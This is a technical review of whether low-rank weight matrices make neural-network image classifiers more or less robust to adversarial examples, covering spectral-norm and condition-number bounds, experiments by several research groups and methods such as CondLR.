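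The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so comparing ‖Qw‖₁ with ‖w‖₁ directly is a better test. Langenberg and colleagues argue that the condition is easy to meet, using the case where only the first k input numbers vary. Projection then deletes the other weights, so ‖w‖₁ cannot rise, but the condition can still fail. For example, if two varying pixels have weights of 1 and an always-black pixel has a weight of 10, projection raises the effective sparsity from 1.19 to 1.41 while lowering the attacker's largest shift from 12ε to 2ε.

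The paper connects the theorem to networks by writing w as a product of several matrices, which gives a network with no activation functions. In this network, the projection lowers the rank of the first weight matrix. The theorem therefore supports low rank mainly in the first layer, and only if that layer keeps the directions in which the data vary.

### The smallest possible stretch at a fixed Frobenius norm

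The argument against low rank concerns the directions that remain. A matrix of rank r has r non-zero singular values, none larger than σ₁, so

‖W‖_F² = σ₁² + … + σ_r² ≤ r σ₁², and therefore σ₁ ≥ ‖W‖_F / √r.

If the Frobenius norm stays fixed, lowering a matrix's rank raises its smallest possible spectral norm. The earlier example matrix has a Frobenius norm of 2.29. For a matrix with that norm, the smallest possible spectral norm is 1.15 at rank 4, 1.62 at rank 2 and 2.29 at rank 1.

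However, a matrix can have a spectral norm well above this minimum. The example matrix has rank 4 and a spectral norm of 2. A rank-2 matrix whose two non-zero singular values are both 1.62 has the same Frobenius norm but a smaller spectral norm, 1.62. At a fixed Frobenius norm, lowering the rank to r forces the spectral norm to increase only if ‖W‖_F/√r exceeds its original value. In the example, this happens at rank 1, where the minimum is 2.29, but not at rank 2 or 3.

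Barsbey and colleagues extend the inequality to matrices that are only approximately low in rank. Take a matrix with h rows and h columns, and let t be the share of the nuclear norm that lies outside the k largest singular values. Then

σ₁ ≥ √((1 − h t²) / k) · ‖W‖_F.

When the matrix has exactly rank k, t is zero and the bound reduces to the earlier inequality. For a 400 × 400 layer, the bound becomes useless once t reaches 5%, so it helps only with matrices very close to low rank.

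Their main theorem on low rank, Theorem 3.1(b), gives an upper bound instead. It also uses the spread b of the k largest singular values, defined by σ_k = (1 − b)σ₁. The spread is 0 if these values are all equal and approaches 1 if the largest is much bigger than the k-th. The theorem states that

σ₁ ≤ (1 − t)/(1 − b) · √h/k · ‖W‖_F.

The proof bounds the sum of the k largest singular values from below and above. Each of these values is at least (1 − b)σ₁, so their sum is at least k(1 − b)σ₁. The sum also equals (1 − t) times the nuclear norm, and the nuclear norm is at most √h times the Frobenius norm.

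A smaller k, a smaller t or a larger b raises this upper bound, but that doesn't show that the spectral norm rises. In the example with k = 2, t is 0.17 and b is 0.5, which gives a bound of 3.8 for a spectral norm of 2. No singular value can exceed the Frobenius norm, which is 2.29 here and so gives a tighter bound. Even for a matrix of exact rank k with no spread, the theorem improves on the Frobenius norm only if k is greater than √h, which is 20 for a 400 × 400 layer. The lower bound therefore better supports the claim that low rank can increase sensitivity.

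A layer's sensitivity depends on how its singular values are spread, which rank does not measure. Barsbey and colleagues compare the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1). In both, the two largest values make up six-sevenths of the total, so cutting the rest loses the same share. If these are the singular values of two layers, each scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1, the spectral norms are 0.97 and 0.70. The layers are equally compressible by this measure, but the first, whose singular values are more uneven, can stretch a small input change about 40% more in the worst case.

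The minimum of ‖W‖_F/√r applies to the l2 norm. A layer that copies the first of its 16 inputs to all 16 outputs has a weight matrix of rank 1, with Frobenius and spectral norms of 4. An l-infinity change of size ε in the input changes each output by at most ε, as it does with the 16 by 16 identity matrix, which has the same Frobenius norm but rank 16. For l-infinity attacks, Barsbey and colleagues use a different bound, Theorem 3.1(a), based on how much of a layer's weight lies in a few rows. They note that l2 and l-infinity sensitivity often rise together, but lower rank alone does not guarantee that they will.

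### Three ways to lower the rank of the same matrix

The effect on sensitivity depends on how a method lowers the rank. The table starts with the singular values of the example matrix and shows the non-zero ones after each change.

| Change | Non-zero singular values | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 2.29 | 2 | 20 |
| Cut to rank 2 | 2, 1 | 2.24 | 2 | 2 |
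| Subtract 0.5 from each, stopping at zero | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Subtract 0.5, then restore the Frobenius norm | 2.18, 0.73 | 2.29 | 2.18 | 3 |

Cutting the matrix to rank 2 leaves its worst-case stretch unchanged. An attacker who changes the input by 0.1 along the first axis still changes the output by 0.2. The cut protects only against changes along the last two axes, which the matrix already stretched least.

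Subtracting the same amount from every singular value is the standard step for a nuclear-norm penalty. It gives the matrix X that minimises ½‖X − W‖_F² + 0.5‖X‖_*, where ‖X‖_* is the nuclear norm. This step lowers the largest output change from 0.2 to 0.15, but rescaling to the original Frobenius norm then raises it to 0.218, above the original 0.2. All three changes produce a matrix of rank 2, but one leaves the spectral norm the same, another lowers it and the third raises it.

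Rescaling also happens in practice. In one experiment, Barsbey and colleagues restored the Frobenius norm after every update to separate the effect of rank from that of the weights' overall size. In ordinary training, the loss can have a similar effect. Smaller weights reduce the margins between scores, and training may enlarge the weights again to recover the margins. A normalisation layer, which rescales the outputs of the layer before it to a standard size, can also undo the shrinkage.

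A smaller spectral norm may not make the label harder to change either. The Lipschitz guarantee depends on the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, and the penalty can reduce both. Suppose a linear classifier uses the example matrix, and an input's whole margin comes from the second axis. Subtracting 0.5 halves the margin but reduces the spectral norm by only a quarter, so the guaranteed l2 radius shrinks by a third. If the margin comes from the first axis instead, both fall by a quarter and the radius stays the same.

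Training with a penalty can do better than a single subtraction, because shrinking a direction raises the loss only if that direction helps to separate the labels. If the most strongly stretched direction contributes nothing to the margin, the penalty can reduce the stretching and lower the spectral norm with little increase in the loss. Whether this happens depends on the data and the strength of the penalty, so the final rank alone doesn't show whether the classifier has become harder to attack.

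### From one layer to several

For a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues combine the layer bounds in Theorem 3.2(b). If the ReLU layers before the final classifier have weight matrices W₁ to W_L, their joint Lipschitz constant K under the l2 norm satisfies

K ≤ ∏ [ (1 − t)/(1 − b) · √h/k · ‖W_l‖_F ] · ∏ A_l.

The first product runs over the L layers and the second over the L − 1 pairs of neighbouring layers. For simplicity, the theorem uses the same k, t and b in every layer. The alignment factor A_l measures how well the directions stretched most by one layer match those stretched most by the next. A further lemma shows that these factors can be taken to be at most 1.

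To find A_l, the proof splits each weight matrix U Σ Vᵀ into U√Σ and √ΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. It then groups the second half of one layer's matrix with the first half of the previous layer's matrix. A diagonal matrix of zeros and ones between them records which ReLUs are active, and the proof takes the worst possible pattern. Because the factors depend on this worst case, they are hard to compute exactly for a wide network, so Barsbey and colleagues estimate them with a search method.

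In the earlier example of two layers that stretch opposite axes, the product of spectral norms gave a bound of 4, while the true value was 0.2. Accounting for alignment multiplies that bound by about 0.22, which lowers it to 0.89, much closer to the true value.

The theorem leads to a bound on adversarial risk. For a classifier with two classes and the logistic loss, an l2 attack with budget ε increases the risk by at most the product of ε, the bound on K and the length of the final weight vector. In a small network with layers of various ranks, this bound correlated at 0.947 with the measured increase in loss but was about ten times too large.

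The argument that lower rank increases sensitivity is weaker for a network than for a single layer. Lower rank raises the minimum spectral norm of each layer when its Frobenius norm is fixed, but multiplying these minimums does not give a lower bound on the network's sensitivity, because the next layer may remove the directions that one layer stretches most. Barsbey and colleagues found no consistent change in alignment between layers as compressibility increased, so the theory does not show how much of the increase in each layer reaches the output.

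### Relative sensitivity and the condition number

The spectral norm and the Lipschitz constant measure absolute sensitivity. Savostianova and colleagues use relative sensitivity, which compares the percentage change in a layer's output with the percentage change in its input. Multiplying the final weight matrix by ten makes the absolute sensitivity ten times larger, even though no predicted label changes, while the relative sensitivity correctly stays the same.

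For an input x and a perturbation δ, the relative sensitivity is

R = (‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖) ÷ (‖δ‖ / ‖x‖).

The condition number of f at x is the largest value of R as the perturbations become very small. The condition number of the whole function, cond(f), is the largest value over all non-zero inputs x. For a network with several layers, Proposition 1 states that

cond(f) ≤ ∏ cond(φ_i) · ∏ cond(W_i),

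where φ_i is the activation function of layer i. The paper defines cond(W) as ‖W‖ ‖W⁺‖, using the pseudo-inverse W⁺. This matrix reverses W in the directions with non-zero singular values and ignores the others. Under the l2 norm, cond(W) is therefore σ₁/σ_r, the same condition number as in the table.

The proof for one matrix is short. The matrix stretches δ by at most σ₁. If it also stretches x by at least σ_r, then

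R = (‖Wδ‖ / ‖δ‖) · (‖x‖ / ‖Wx‖) ≤ σ₁ / σ_r.

In a network, the relative change in one step's output is the relative change in the next step's input, so the condition numbers multiply. Savostianova and colleagues use this result to explain why low-rank training can reduce robustness. They argue that the singular values of low-rank layers grow very large to make up for the missing parameters, and that the layers' condition numbers grow too.

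### Inputs that a low-rank layer discards

The step that assumes ‖Wx‖ ≥ σ_r‖x‖ fails for many low-rank matrices. A rank-deficient matrix sends some nonzero inputs to zero. If x has a component in this null space, ‖Wx‖ can be far smaller than σ_r‖x‖.

For example, the diagonal matrix with singular values 2, 1, 0 and 0 maps the input x = (0, 0.01, 1, 0) to (0, 0.01, 0, 0). The input has length almost 1, but the output has length 0.01 because the matrix discards the third number. Changing the input by 0.01 along the first axis changes the output by 0.02. This is a 1% change in the input and a 200% change in the output, so the relative sensitivity is about 200, even though the condition number computed with the pseudo-inverse is only 2.

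Making the second input number smaller raises the relative sensitivity without limit. If x lies in the null space, the output is zero and its relative change has no finite value. The proposition is therefore false for rank-deficient layers whose inputs can point in any direction, and so is the paper's statement that a linear function f(x) = Ax has the same condition number as A. Even when A is invertible, the condition number of f at x depends on x, and only its largest value equals cond(A).

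The bound does hold if every layer's inputs lie in its row space, the set of directions perpendicular to the null space. It can also be repaired for other inputs. If P is the projection onto the row space, then ‖Wx‖ is at least σ_r‖Px‖, and for a single layer

R ≤ (σ₁ / σ_r) · (‖x‖ / ‖Px‖).

The extra factor measures how much of the input the layer discards. In the example it is about 100, which gives the correct value of 200. If the layer keeps the whole subspace in which the data lie, the factor is 1. A lower-rank layer may discard more of each input, and then its relative sensitivity can rise even while σ₁/σ_r falls.

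Full-rank layers can have the same problem. A layer with 784 inputs and 20 outputs has a null space of at least 764 dimensions, whatever its weights. The ReLU also discards information by setting negative numbers to zero. It turns the input (−1, 0.01) into (0, 0.01), so adding 0.01 to the second number doubles the output but changes the input by only about 1%. Savostianova and colleagues' list of activation functions for their proposition includes the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant, but not the ordinary ReLU.

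They give the leaky ReLU a condition number of 1. This is correct for a single number, but for a vector measured in the l2 norm, the condition number can be as high as 1 divided by the leaky ReLU's slope for negative inputs. With a slope of 0.01, that limit is 100 per layer. The bound is still finite, but controlling the weight matrices alone does not keep it small.

Part of the confusion comes from using one condition number for different problems. According to MathWorks' *what is the condition number of a matrix* (2017), a condition number depends on both the matrix and the task, and the familiar one describes the sensitivity of the inverse. Recovering x from Wx greatly magnifies errors in any direction with a tiny singular value. A classifier computes Wx and never inverts it, so a tiny singular value matters only if real inputs lie largely along the direction it shrinks.

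The condition number is also a poor measure of absolute sensitivity. In the table, cutting the matrix to rank 2 lowers the condition number from 20 to 2 but leaves the spectral norm at 2. Subtracting and rescaling lowers the condition number to 3 but raises the spectral norm to 2.18. A rank-1 matrix has only one non-zero singular value, so its condition number is 1, the lowest possible, but its spectral norm is the largest possible for a given Frobenius norm.

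Schotthöfer and colleagues, who use the same condition-number bound, compared a layer of VGG16, an image classifier, after ordinary training and after low-rank training. Its largest singular value and its condition number were both higher after low-rank training. With ordinary training, the layer had 128 singular values, ranging from 0.94 to 1.86, and a condition number of 1.97. With low-rank training, it had 64 non-zero singular values, ranging from 0.82 to 2.78, and a condition number of 3.38, counting only the non-zero values.

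Most of this increase came from the largest singular value, which was 49% higher, while the smallest was 13% lower. The low-rank layer was therefore also more sensitive in absolute terms, at least in the direction it stretched most. The 49% increase is in line with the fixed-norm argument, in which halving the rank at a fixed Frobenius norm raises the minimum spectral norm by 41%, although the Frobenius norm was not held fixed here. Schotthöfer and colleagues caution that the difference may be smaller in other layers and architectures.

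## Are low-rank networks robust, and are robust networks low-rank?

Experiments on small networks have supported both ideas, but experiments on larger ones have mostly contradicted them. In 2019, Langenberg and colleagues reported that adversarial training lowers the rank of weight matrices, and that low-rank, sparse matrices make a network harder to fool. Later that year, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues found neither effect in ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier (*Truth or Backpropaganda?*). Barsbey and colleagues then found that lower rank makes networks easier to fool if the overall size of the weights stays the same. Much of the disagreement arises because other things changed along with the rank.

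### Small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Langenberg and colleagues attacked two networks with FGSM, 20-step PGD and a third gradient method. The first network had five hidden layers of 20 tanh units each and classified MNIST digits. The second had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, followed by two ordinary layers. It classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes. All the attacks had an l-infinity budget of 0.05. That budget was enough to fool the normally trained networks on almost every image, but it is only a fifth of the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues had used on MNIST.

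Further training of the normally trained networks on adversarial examples, made with FGSM or PGD, lowered the effective rank of some layers in the MNIST network. The rank fell most in the first layer, whose 20 by 784 weight matrix looked like noise before and showed strongly correlated patterns afterwards. In the convolutional network, the effective rank of the second layer fell only slightly. The weights also became sparser, with more of them close to zero.

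The always-black pixels in MNIST may explain why the first layer changed most. Ordinary gradient descent leaves the weights on these pixels at their random starting values, and a wide random matrix has fairly equal singular values, so its effective rank is high. During adversarial training, the attack brightens these pixels, so their weights raise the loss and training shrinks those weights. Colour photographs have no always-black pixels, so this effect may not appear with them.

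To test the reverse, Langenberg and colleagues trained networks on clean images with penalties on the weights, including the nuclear norm and the l1 norm. They measured the fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified images whose label an attack changes. Penalising the first layer of the MNIST network lowered this ratio substantially. In the convolutional network, strengthening the nuclear-norm penalty on the second layer while keeping the l1 penalty fixed lowered it further. This is the paper's best evidence that low rank helps, because only the nuclear-norm penalty changed. No combination of penalties matched adversarial training, and they conclude that low rank and sparsity do not fully explain its success.

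The penalties also reduced accuracy on clean images, which the fooling ratio does not measure because it excludes images that the network already gets wrong. In the convolutional network, clean accuracy was 89.2% with the l1 penalty alone, 84.0% with the strongest nuclear-norm penalty added, and 86.4% with PGD training. The network trained with the strongest penalty was therefore both less accurate and less robust than the adversarially trained one.

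### Two ways to measure the rank of a convolution

The stored weights of a convolutional layer differ from the matrix that maps its inputs to its outputs. Langenberg and colleagues arranged the stored weights into a matrix by flattening each filter into a row. The second layer of their network had 32 filters with 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 weights each, so its matrix was 32 by 288.

They justified this by assuming that the image patches a filter applies to do not overlap. With m such patches, the full matrix has the same singular values as the flattened one, each repeated m times. They state that the two matrices have the same effective rank, but the repetition makes the full matrix's effective rank √m times larger. This error doesn't affect comparisons between networks of the same design, because the factor is the same for all of them.

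The overlap between patches matters more, because patches do overlap in most convolutional networks and the flattened matrix can then be misleading. Suppose the input is four numbers arranged in a circle, and a filter adds each number to its neighbour. The flattened filter (1, 1) has one singular value, 1.41, and so does the filter (1.41, 0), which multiplies each number by 1.41. However, the full 4 by 4 matrix has singular values of 2, 1.41, 1.41 and 0 for the first filter, and four values of 1.41 for the second. Flattening hides the first matrix's lower rank and larger spectral norm.

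Goldblum and colleagues worked with the full matrix, which is 65,536 by 65,536 for a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 by 32 image. They found its singular values using Sedghi, Gupta and Long's 2018 method, which takes a Fourier transform of the filters without building the matrix.

### Forcing the rank of ResNet-18 down or up

Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. They trained some networks normally and others on seven-step PGD examples with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. They then trained the networks for 15 more passes through the data, periodically editing the singular values. They lowered the rank by setting all values below a threshold to zero, and raised the effective rank by capping the largest values, which made the values more equal.

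They also tested ResNet-18 without its skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. A block with a skip connection can pass on every direction of its input even if its weight matrices have low rank, so removing the skip connections gives a cleaner test. The table shows the percentage robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a network without convolutions.

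| Network and data | Training | Budget | Rank unchanged | Rank lowered | Rank raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 1/255 | 31.98 | 31.53 | 22.01 |
| Without skips, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 1/255 | 31.34 | 30.37 | 18.81 |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 1/255 | 28.94 | 28.48 | 26.63 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 1/255 | 17.50 | 17.63 | 16.95 |
| Without skips, CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 1/255 | 13.70 | 13.53 | 11.74 |
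| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 8/255 | 35.38 | 33.68 | 35.55 |
| Without skips, CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 8/255 | 35.95 | 33.97 | 36.45 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | adversarial | 8/255 | 17.81 | 16.64 | 16.80 |
| Without skips, CIFAR-100 | adversarial | 8/255 | 17.62 | 16.77 | 17.72 |

Lowering the rank reduced the robust accuracy of all four adversarially trained networks, by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Their clean accuracy also fell by about a point, which accounts for part of the loss. Raising the rank changed robust accuracy by half a point or less in three of the networks and reduced it by a point in the other. The paper gives one figure per network and doesn't report the variation between runs. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about half a point for a robust accuracy near 35%, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

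In the normally trained ResNets, the 8/255 attack succeeded on almost every image, so only the 1/255 results can show a difference. Lowering the rank had almost no effect on robust accuracy, which fits the theory because removing small singular values leaves the spectral norm unchanged. But raising the rank reduced robust accuracy in all five normally trained networks, including drops of 10.0 and 12.5 points in the two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10.

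Goldblum and colleagues conclude that rank plays "little to no role" in how well convolutional networks classify images. The ten-point drop doesn't fit this conclusion well. The drop is also surprising because capping the largest singular values lowers the spectral norm, which by the Lipschitz argument should make a layer less sensitive to changes in its input.

One possible explanation is ResNet-18's batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's outputs. Capping the earlier example matrix's singular values of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 at 0.5 gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. If rescaling then restores the Frobenius norm, they become 1.32, 1.32, 1.32 and 0.26. The spectral norm is still lower than it was before capping, but the layer responds 2.6 times as strongly as it originally did along the last two directions. If images vary little in those directions, the stronger response helps an attacker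 without improving classification.

On this account, the drop is evidence against making the singular values more equal in a normally trained network. It does not support low rank, because lowering the rank brought no clear gain in any of the nine networks. The adversarially trained networks may have avoided the drop because they kept training on attacked images between edits, which would have corrected any new sensitivity.

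Goldblum and colleagues changed only the rank in their experiment, while Langenberg and colleagues had earlier claimed a benefit for matrices that are both low in rank and sparse.

### Lowering the rank at a fixed weight size

Barsbey and colleagues first trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 ReLU units on MNIST. They added a nuclear-norm penalty and rescaled the first weight matrix to a fixed Frobenius norm after every update. As they strengthened the penalty, the singular values became more concentrated and robust accuracy fell sharply.

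The design alone was likely to increase sensitivity somewhat, because at a fixed Frobenius norm a low enough rank forces the spectral norm up. The experiment adds evidence that attacks exploit this. As the penalty grew, the perturbations aligned more closely with the directions that the layer stretched most, and they changed the hidden layer's output by a larger fraction.

A follow-up on CIFAR-10 compared two such networks, one with the penalty and one without. Across 100 images, attacks on the unpenalised network used all of the 20 most stretched directions, while attacks on the penalised network concentrated on a few. In one example, PGD found a strongly stretched direction within six steps. An attack with access only to the network's output scores also found such directions, after about 200 steps.

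Barsbey and colleagues next tested larger networks, using factorised layers to limit the rank. They attacked them with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. For networks without full adversarial training, they used small budgets of 0.125 under l2 and 2/255 under l-infinity, because larger ones would have left too little robust accuracy to compare. In a network with four hidden layers of 2,000 units, again at a fixed Frobenius norm, robust accuracy fell as the rank was reduced. It also fell in ResNet-18 with ordinary weight decay, so the effect does not depend on fixing the norm. In both cases, the ratio of robust to clean accuracy fell too, so lower clean accuracy does not fully explain the loss of robustness.

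The pattern was similar for VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and for a wide ResNet on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The pattern also held in ResNet-18 under FGSM, AutoAttack and Square Attack. Since Square Attack uses no gradients, gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result.

### Adversarial training, transfer and universal perturbations

Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained networks on batches in which half the images were PGD examples, and tested them at the full l2 budget of 0.5. Adversarial training made every network more robust, but those with lower rank were still less robust than the rest. This agrees with the small losses in robustness that Goldblum and colleagues found after lowering the rank of adversarially trained networks.

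Several of their broader results concern row sparsity, in which a few rows of a weight matrix hold most of the weight. A matrix with only a few non-zero rows has low rank, but a low-rank matrix need not have sparse rows. These results therefore support the general idea that concentrated weights are easier to attack, but they are only indirect evidence about rank:

- **Transformers.** A penalty favouring sparse rows cut the robust accuracy of a Swin Transformer, an image classifier, from 38.4% to 8.3% on SVHN. Clean accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 87.5%. In a second transformer on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 38.3% to 11.1%, but clean accuracy also fell by nine points.
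- **Transfer learning.** The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the row penalty, froze all layers except the last, and retrained the last one for CIFAR-10. The stronger the original penalty, the less robust the network was on the new task.
- **Universal perturbations.** These are single changes that fool a network on many different inputs. At a fixed Frobenius norm, sparser rows made networks more vulnerable to them. Larger weights without sparser rows made networks more vulnerable to ordinary attacks but not to universal ones.

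The last result suggests that concentrated weights make many inputs vulnerable in the same directions, while larger weights mostly make each input easier to attack separately.

The bound of Barsbey and colleagues had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured increase in loss in low-rank networks, but the test was simple. The networks had two hidden layers of 300 units and only had to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The bound also depends on the Frobenius norms and on the alignment between layers, so the correlation is stronger evidence for the bound as a whole than for rank as the cause.

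Two newer papers reach opposite conclusions about rank. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay. Stronger weight decay left the networks with fewer effective dimensions and made attacks on different classes more alike. The paper suggests that penalties that lower rank may increase vulnerability, but similarity between attacks is only indirect evidence of vulnerability.

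*Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that language models lost less accuracy under attack after low-rank factorisation. It attributes this to the removal of small singular values, which lowers the condition number. But removing them doesn't lower the spectral norm, so this benefit does not follow from the Lipschitz argument. A smaller drop also does not necessarily mean greater robustness, because a compressed model that starts with lower accuracy has less accuracy to lose.

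### Rank and weight size change together

Training can reduce a nuclear-norm penalty by shrinking the weights, lowering the rank, or both. Langenberg and colleagues measured effective rank and sparsity, which don't depend on the size of the weights, and did not report how much the weights shrank. Their penalised networks probably had smaller weights as well as lower rank, and either change could have made them more robust.

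Barsbey and colleagues give direct evidence that weight size affects robustness. When they fixed the Frobenius norm at increasingly large values, without any sparsity penalty, robust accuracy fell. They also tried group lasso, a common penalty that both makes rows sparser and shrinks the weights. Very weak penalties made ResNet-18 slightly more robust, but stronger ones made it less robust. Their explanation is that smaller weights help at first, until the harm from concentrated weights exceeds the benefit.

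Shrinking all the weights equally would not explain the gains. In a ReLU network without bias terms, it multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so no predicted labels change on clean or attacked images. But a penalty mostly shrinks weights that the classifier doesn't need, such as those on always-black pixels. Ordinary weight decay does this too, so it would have been a useful comparison for the nuclear-norm penalty.

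The l1 penalty may also contribute to the gains, because it directly reduces the sum of the absolute weights, which determines how far an l-infinity attack can shift a linear score. In one MNIST experiment by Barsbey and colleagues, an l1 penalty offset the harm from row sparsity under l-infinity attacks, but not the harm from low rank under l2 attacks. Langenberg and colleagues combined l1 and nuclear-norm penalties in their convolutional network and tested it under l-infinity attacks, where l1 penalties help most. Strengthening the nuclear-norm penalty brought further gains, which the l1 penalty cannot explain but smaller weights could.

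Which effect is stronger may depend on the network's design. The small networks of Langenberg and colleagues had no normalisation layers, so the effect of smaller weights in one layer carried through to the next. In ResNet-18, batch normalisation largely undoes the shrinkage but leaves the singular values concentrated. The same penalty could therefore help a small network and harm a ResNet. None of the three studies tested this directly, for instance by adding normalisation to the small networks.

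### Do robust networks have low rank?

*The Grokked Illusion* (2026), a paper on how networks forget, still cites Langenberg and colleagues for the claim that adversarial training lowers rank, although it calls the relationship between effective rank and robustness context-dependent. Goldblum and colleagues had already found that robust ResNet-18 networks did not have consistently low effective rank.

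The largest comparison also suggests that robust networks are not low-rank. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared 71 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with normally trained models of the same designs. The models contained about 616 million 3 by 3 filters. In the normal models, a single pattern accounted for 67% of the variation among filters, while in the robust models the variation was more evenly spread. The robust models also had fewer near-zero filters, and the sets of filters behind different output channels were closer to perpendicular.

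The last finding is the most relevant to rank, because a flattened matrix whose rows are perpendicular and equally long has equal singular values, and so the highest possible effective rank. Gavrikov and Keuper scaled the rows to the same length before measuring the angles, so their result suggests that robust models have a higher effective rank, at least after this scaling. As with the measurements of Langenberg and colleagues, the result is also limited because the flattened matrix does not give the singular values of the full convolution.

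The first layer was an exception, where normal models had varied filters but almost all the robust models had many filters that only took a weighted sum of the colour channels. In the deepest layers, the robust models had richer and more varied filters than the normal ones. Langenberg and colleagues found their largest drop in rank in the first layer of the MNIST network, so the two studies may agree about early layers and differ mainly about later ones. The filters of robust and normal models also differed less on harder data, with a measure of the difference falling from 0.55 on CIFAR-10 to 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

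*Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (2020) also found that singular values became less spread out as adversarial training got stronger. On CIFAR-10, their standard deviation fell by a total of 4.75 in some layers and rose by a total of 0.44 in the others. This doesn't establish whether the effective rank rose. The standard deviation can fall because the singular values become more equal, which raises the effective rank, or because they all shrink in proportion, which leaves it unchanged.

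The Jacobian may be a better thing to measure than the weight matrices. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) measured this matrix, which describes how small changes to a particular input affect the output of the network's second-to-last layer. The Jacobian's singular values became much smaller with adversarial training but barely changed with a penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices. A network can therefore become less sensitive around real images without a matching change in each layer's weights.

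### Narrow networks lose features and wide ones gain them

Network width may help explain why results differ between small and large networks. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many features a layer represents. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of the layer's outputs as a combination of a few learned features. They then measured how evenly activity was shared among the features. Ten equally active features count as ten, but the count is close to one if a single feature dominates.

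PGD training raised this count in some cases and lowered it in others. In networks with a single hidden layer trained on MNIST, it lowered the count when the layer had 8 to 32 units and raised it when the layer had 128 to 512. Harder tasks lowered the count. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the count in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. In a version a quarter as wide, the deep layers did not gain features.

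Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network without it has to drop some. The MNIST network of Langenberg and colleagues had 20 units per layer, which is in the range where adversarial training reduced the number of features. The number of features is not a measure of rank, because a layer can represent more features than it has units, and the count also depends on how well the autoencoder works. But the rank of the weights could plausibly fall in a narrow network that drops features and rise in a wide one that adds them.

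*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found the same loss of features in toy models, which have to represent many features with few units. Adversarially trained models lost more features than normally trained ones at every setting in the study.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a related result, although the rank is that of an added adapter and not of the model's own weight matrices. The adapter was adversarially trained on top of the language model Llama-3.1-8B to classify film reviews. Rank 4 was enough to learn the task but not to resist attacks, which succeeded 94% of the time. At rank 64 they succeeded 15% of the time, while clean accuracy stayed at 98%.

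## Which low-rank methods have improved robustness, and against which attacks?

Several methods make low-rank networks more robust than plain low-rank training does by keeping the singular values close together. However, most of the reported gains were measured against one-step attacks, and testing with PGD shrinks them or casts doubt on them. In the one direct test, this approach worked better on a full-rank network. The best-supported gains come from using low-rank structure in the data. Projecting images onto a small subspace has improved guarantees that hold against every attack within the perturbation budget.

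### Keeping the singular values in a narrow band

The method of Savostianova and colleagues, CondLR, trains each layer in the factorised form W = U S Vᵀ and stops its singular values from drifting apart. The trainer first chooses the rank of each layer from the share of parameters to remove. For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer, removing 50% leaves a rank of 224 and removing 80% leaves 95. Each iteration then has four steps:

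1. Take a gradient step on U and on V, then make their columns perpendicular and of length one again.
2. Take a gradient step on the small core S.
3. Compute the singular values of S and their root mean square s.
4. Move every singular value outside the band from s − e to s + e to the nearest edge, where e = τs/(2 + τ).

This choice of e keeps the condition number at or below 1 + τ. For the earlier example matrix, s is 1.15, and τ = 0.1 gives a band from 1.09 to 1.20. The singular values 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 become 1.20, 1.09, 1.09 and 1.09. The spectral norm falls by 40%, but the smallest singular value becomes about eleven times as large.

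The band also makes training more stable. The gradients for U and V contain the inverse of SSᵀ, which becomes very large when a singular value of S is close to zero. Savostianova and colleagues prove that if ordinary training stays near low-rank matrices with almost equal singular values, CondLR ends up close to the same weights. The theorem does not guarantee robustness against attacks.

The table shows results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with an l-infinity budget of 0.006 (about 1.5/255). Cayley SGD is an existing method that keeps full-size weight matrices orthogonal, so their condition number is 1.

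| Method | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0% | 90.9 | 46.4 |
| Cayley SGD | 0% | 89.7 | 45.1 |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | 90.0 | 38.6 |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 50% | 91.3 | 41.6 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 91.2 | 52.1 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 50% | 90.0 | 48.8 |
| Plain low-rank | 80% | 88.1 | 32.3 |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 80% | 90.5 | 42.4 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 90.6 | 37.6 |
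| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 80% | 88.8 | 37.9 |

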